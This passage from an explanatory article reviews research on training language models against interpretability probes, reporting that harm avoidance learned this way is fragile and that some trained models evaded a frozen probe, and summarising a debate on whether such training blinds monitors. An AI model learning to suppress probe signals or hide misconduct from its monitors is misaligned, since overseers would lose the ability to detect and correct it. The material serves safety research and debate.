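However, the improvement was easy to undo by accident. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations. The harmfulness of the model trained with 16 refitted probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, while that of the ordinary Llama rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the new training overrode the small set of added weights that held the improvement. Whatever the cause, the model seems to have learned a fragile avoidance of harmful behaviour rather than a settled disposition against it. A routine update could bring the behaviour back, and the developer would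 need a monitor that still worked after the update to notice.

The honesty results look more like real improvement, because the answers stayed coherent and often corrected the user's false premise.

### What a fresh probe can still read

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes to see whether the models still represented harmfulness and dishonesty in a form that such probes could detect. For models trained with continuously refitted probes, the new probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 for the original models. A new probe could also detect harmfulness in the models that had evaded a frozen probe.

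This is good evidence that the training didn't erase the distinction, but the test used labelled answers from existing data sets. It shows that the trained model's activations still separate harmful from harmless text when the model reads it. A monitor has to detect the model's own misconduct, which the model might represent differently. The new probes were also much weaker on MASK, where AUROC was 0.73 for the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 after training.

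In a similar reply, which turned a harmful request into a dessert recipe, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable. It could also mean that the probe reacts to an alarming word regardless of how the model uses it.

The study tested only models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and training runs of at most 50 steps. A larger model, or one trained for much longer, might learn to lower the score in ways that no linear probe can detect.

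Wehner and Fritz (2025) had earlier found in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that how a developer uses the score may matter. They had Gemma-3-1B write five replies to each toxic comment, then trained it to prefer the reply with the lowest toxicity score over the one with the highest. The scores came from either probes or a text classifier. Before training, 23 per cent of the replies were toxic.

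| Source of the scores | Toxic replies afterwards | AUROC of probes not used in training | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Surprisingly, training on the text classifier's scores damaged the probes more than training on probe scores did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing between replies by their probe scores rewards the model for preserving the distinction that the probe detects. When they added the probe's score directly to the loss while training on toxic comments, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a new probe reached 0.973.

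Each result comes from a single run on a small model. Wehner and Fritz describe the measurements as noisy, and they can't tell whether training removed the toxic processing or only kept it from showing in the replies.

### The dispute over training on internal signals

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on the methods they use to inspect how it reached that output. If a probe that played no part in training stops firing, the misconduct may well have stopped. But if the developer trained the model to keep the probe from firing, the misconduct may have stopped or the probe may no longer detect it, and the developer can no longer use that probe to tell which.

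The argument became more pressing in 2026, partly because the company Goodfire wants to use interpretability tools to shape what a model learns from each piece of training data. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, defends this research but does not claim that developers should already apply it to their most advanced models. Nanda argues that all training optimises for some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether internal measures are worse than others. Some goals, such as behaving well for reasons other than being watched, may also be easier to specify using a model's internals.

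Nanda adds that training tends to find the easiest solution. If a model can do its task equally well in a good way or a bad way, a weak internal signal may be enough to make it learn the good one. But if the bad behaviour earns a large reward, training pushes the model much harder to get round the signal. This would make probes more suitable for guiding how a model generalises than for suppressing highly rewarded misconduct.

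A commenter on Nanda's essay replied that a developer who trains on outputs can still check the model's reasoning and activations, but one who trains on activations may have nothing deeper to check. The commenter also expects AI companies to use any method that works until somebody proves that it hides misconduct. Nanda answers that different tools may fail separately, so a non-linear probe might still work after a linear one fails. Nanda also points out that nobody yet has a lie detector reliable enough to trust as a final test. This weakens the claim that training would destroy something valuable today, but developers could still lose a better test before they finish building it.

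Nanda expected regular refitting to make the training more effective but also more dangerous, because it pushes the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. The September 2026 results support the prediction about effectiveness but give little support to the one about danger, although some later layers did become harder to read when the researchers trained a new probe from scratch at every step. Fifty steps on small models are too few to settle the question.

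*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the case against training language models in this way but defends a different design, inspired by the brain. In that design, one part of the system holds beliefs and another holds desires. A probe reads the beliefs, and the resulting reward changes only the desires, so training doesn't directly reshape what the probe reads. Byrnes acknowledges that the system could still find, by chance, a form of deception that the probe misses and learn to repeat it. Language models also don't separate beliefs from desires this cleanly, so the design offers little help to a developer who wants to train one now.

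*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* recommends that developers who train on a model's internals anyway evaluate the version from before that training and trust the new version no more than the old one. It also warns against alternating this training with training for new abilities, because each round could create new misconduct and then remove only the kinds that the tools detect. The training hasn't compromised the old version's probe readings, but testing that version can't reveal misconduct that first appears in the new one.
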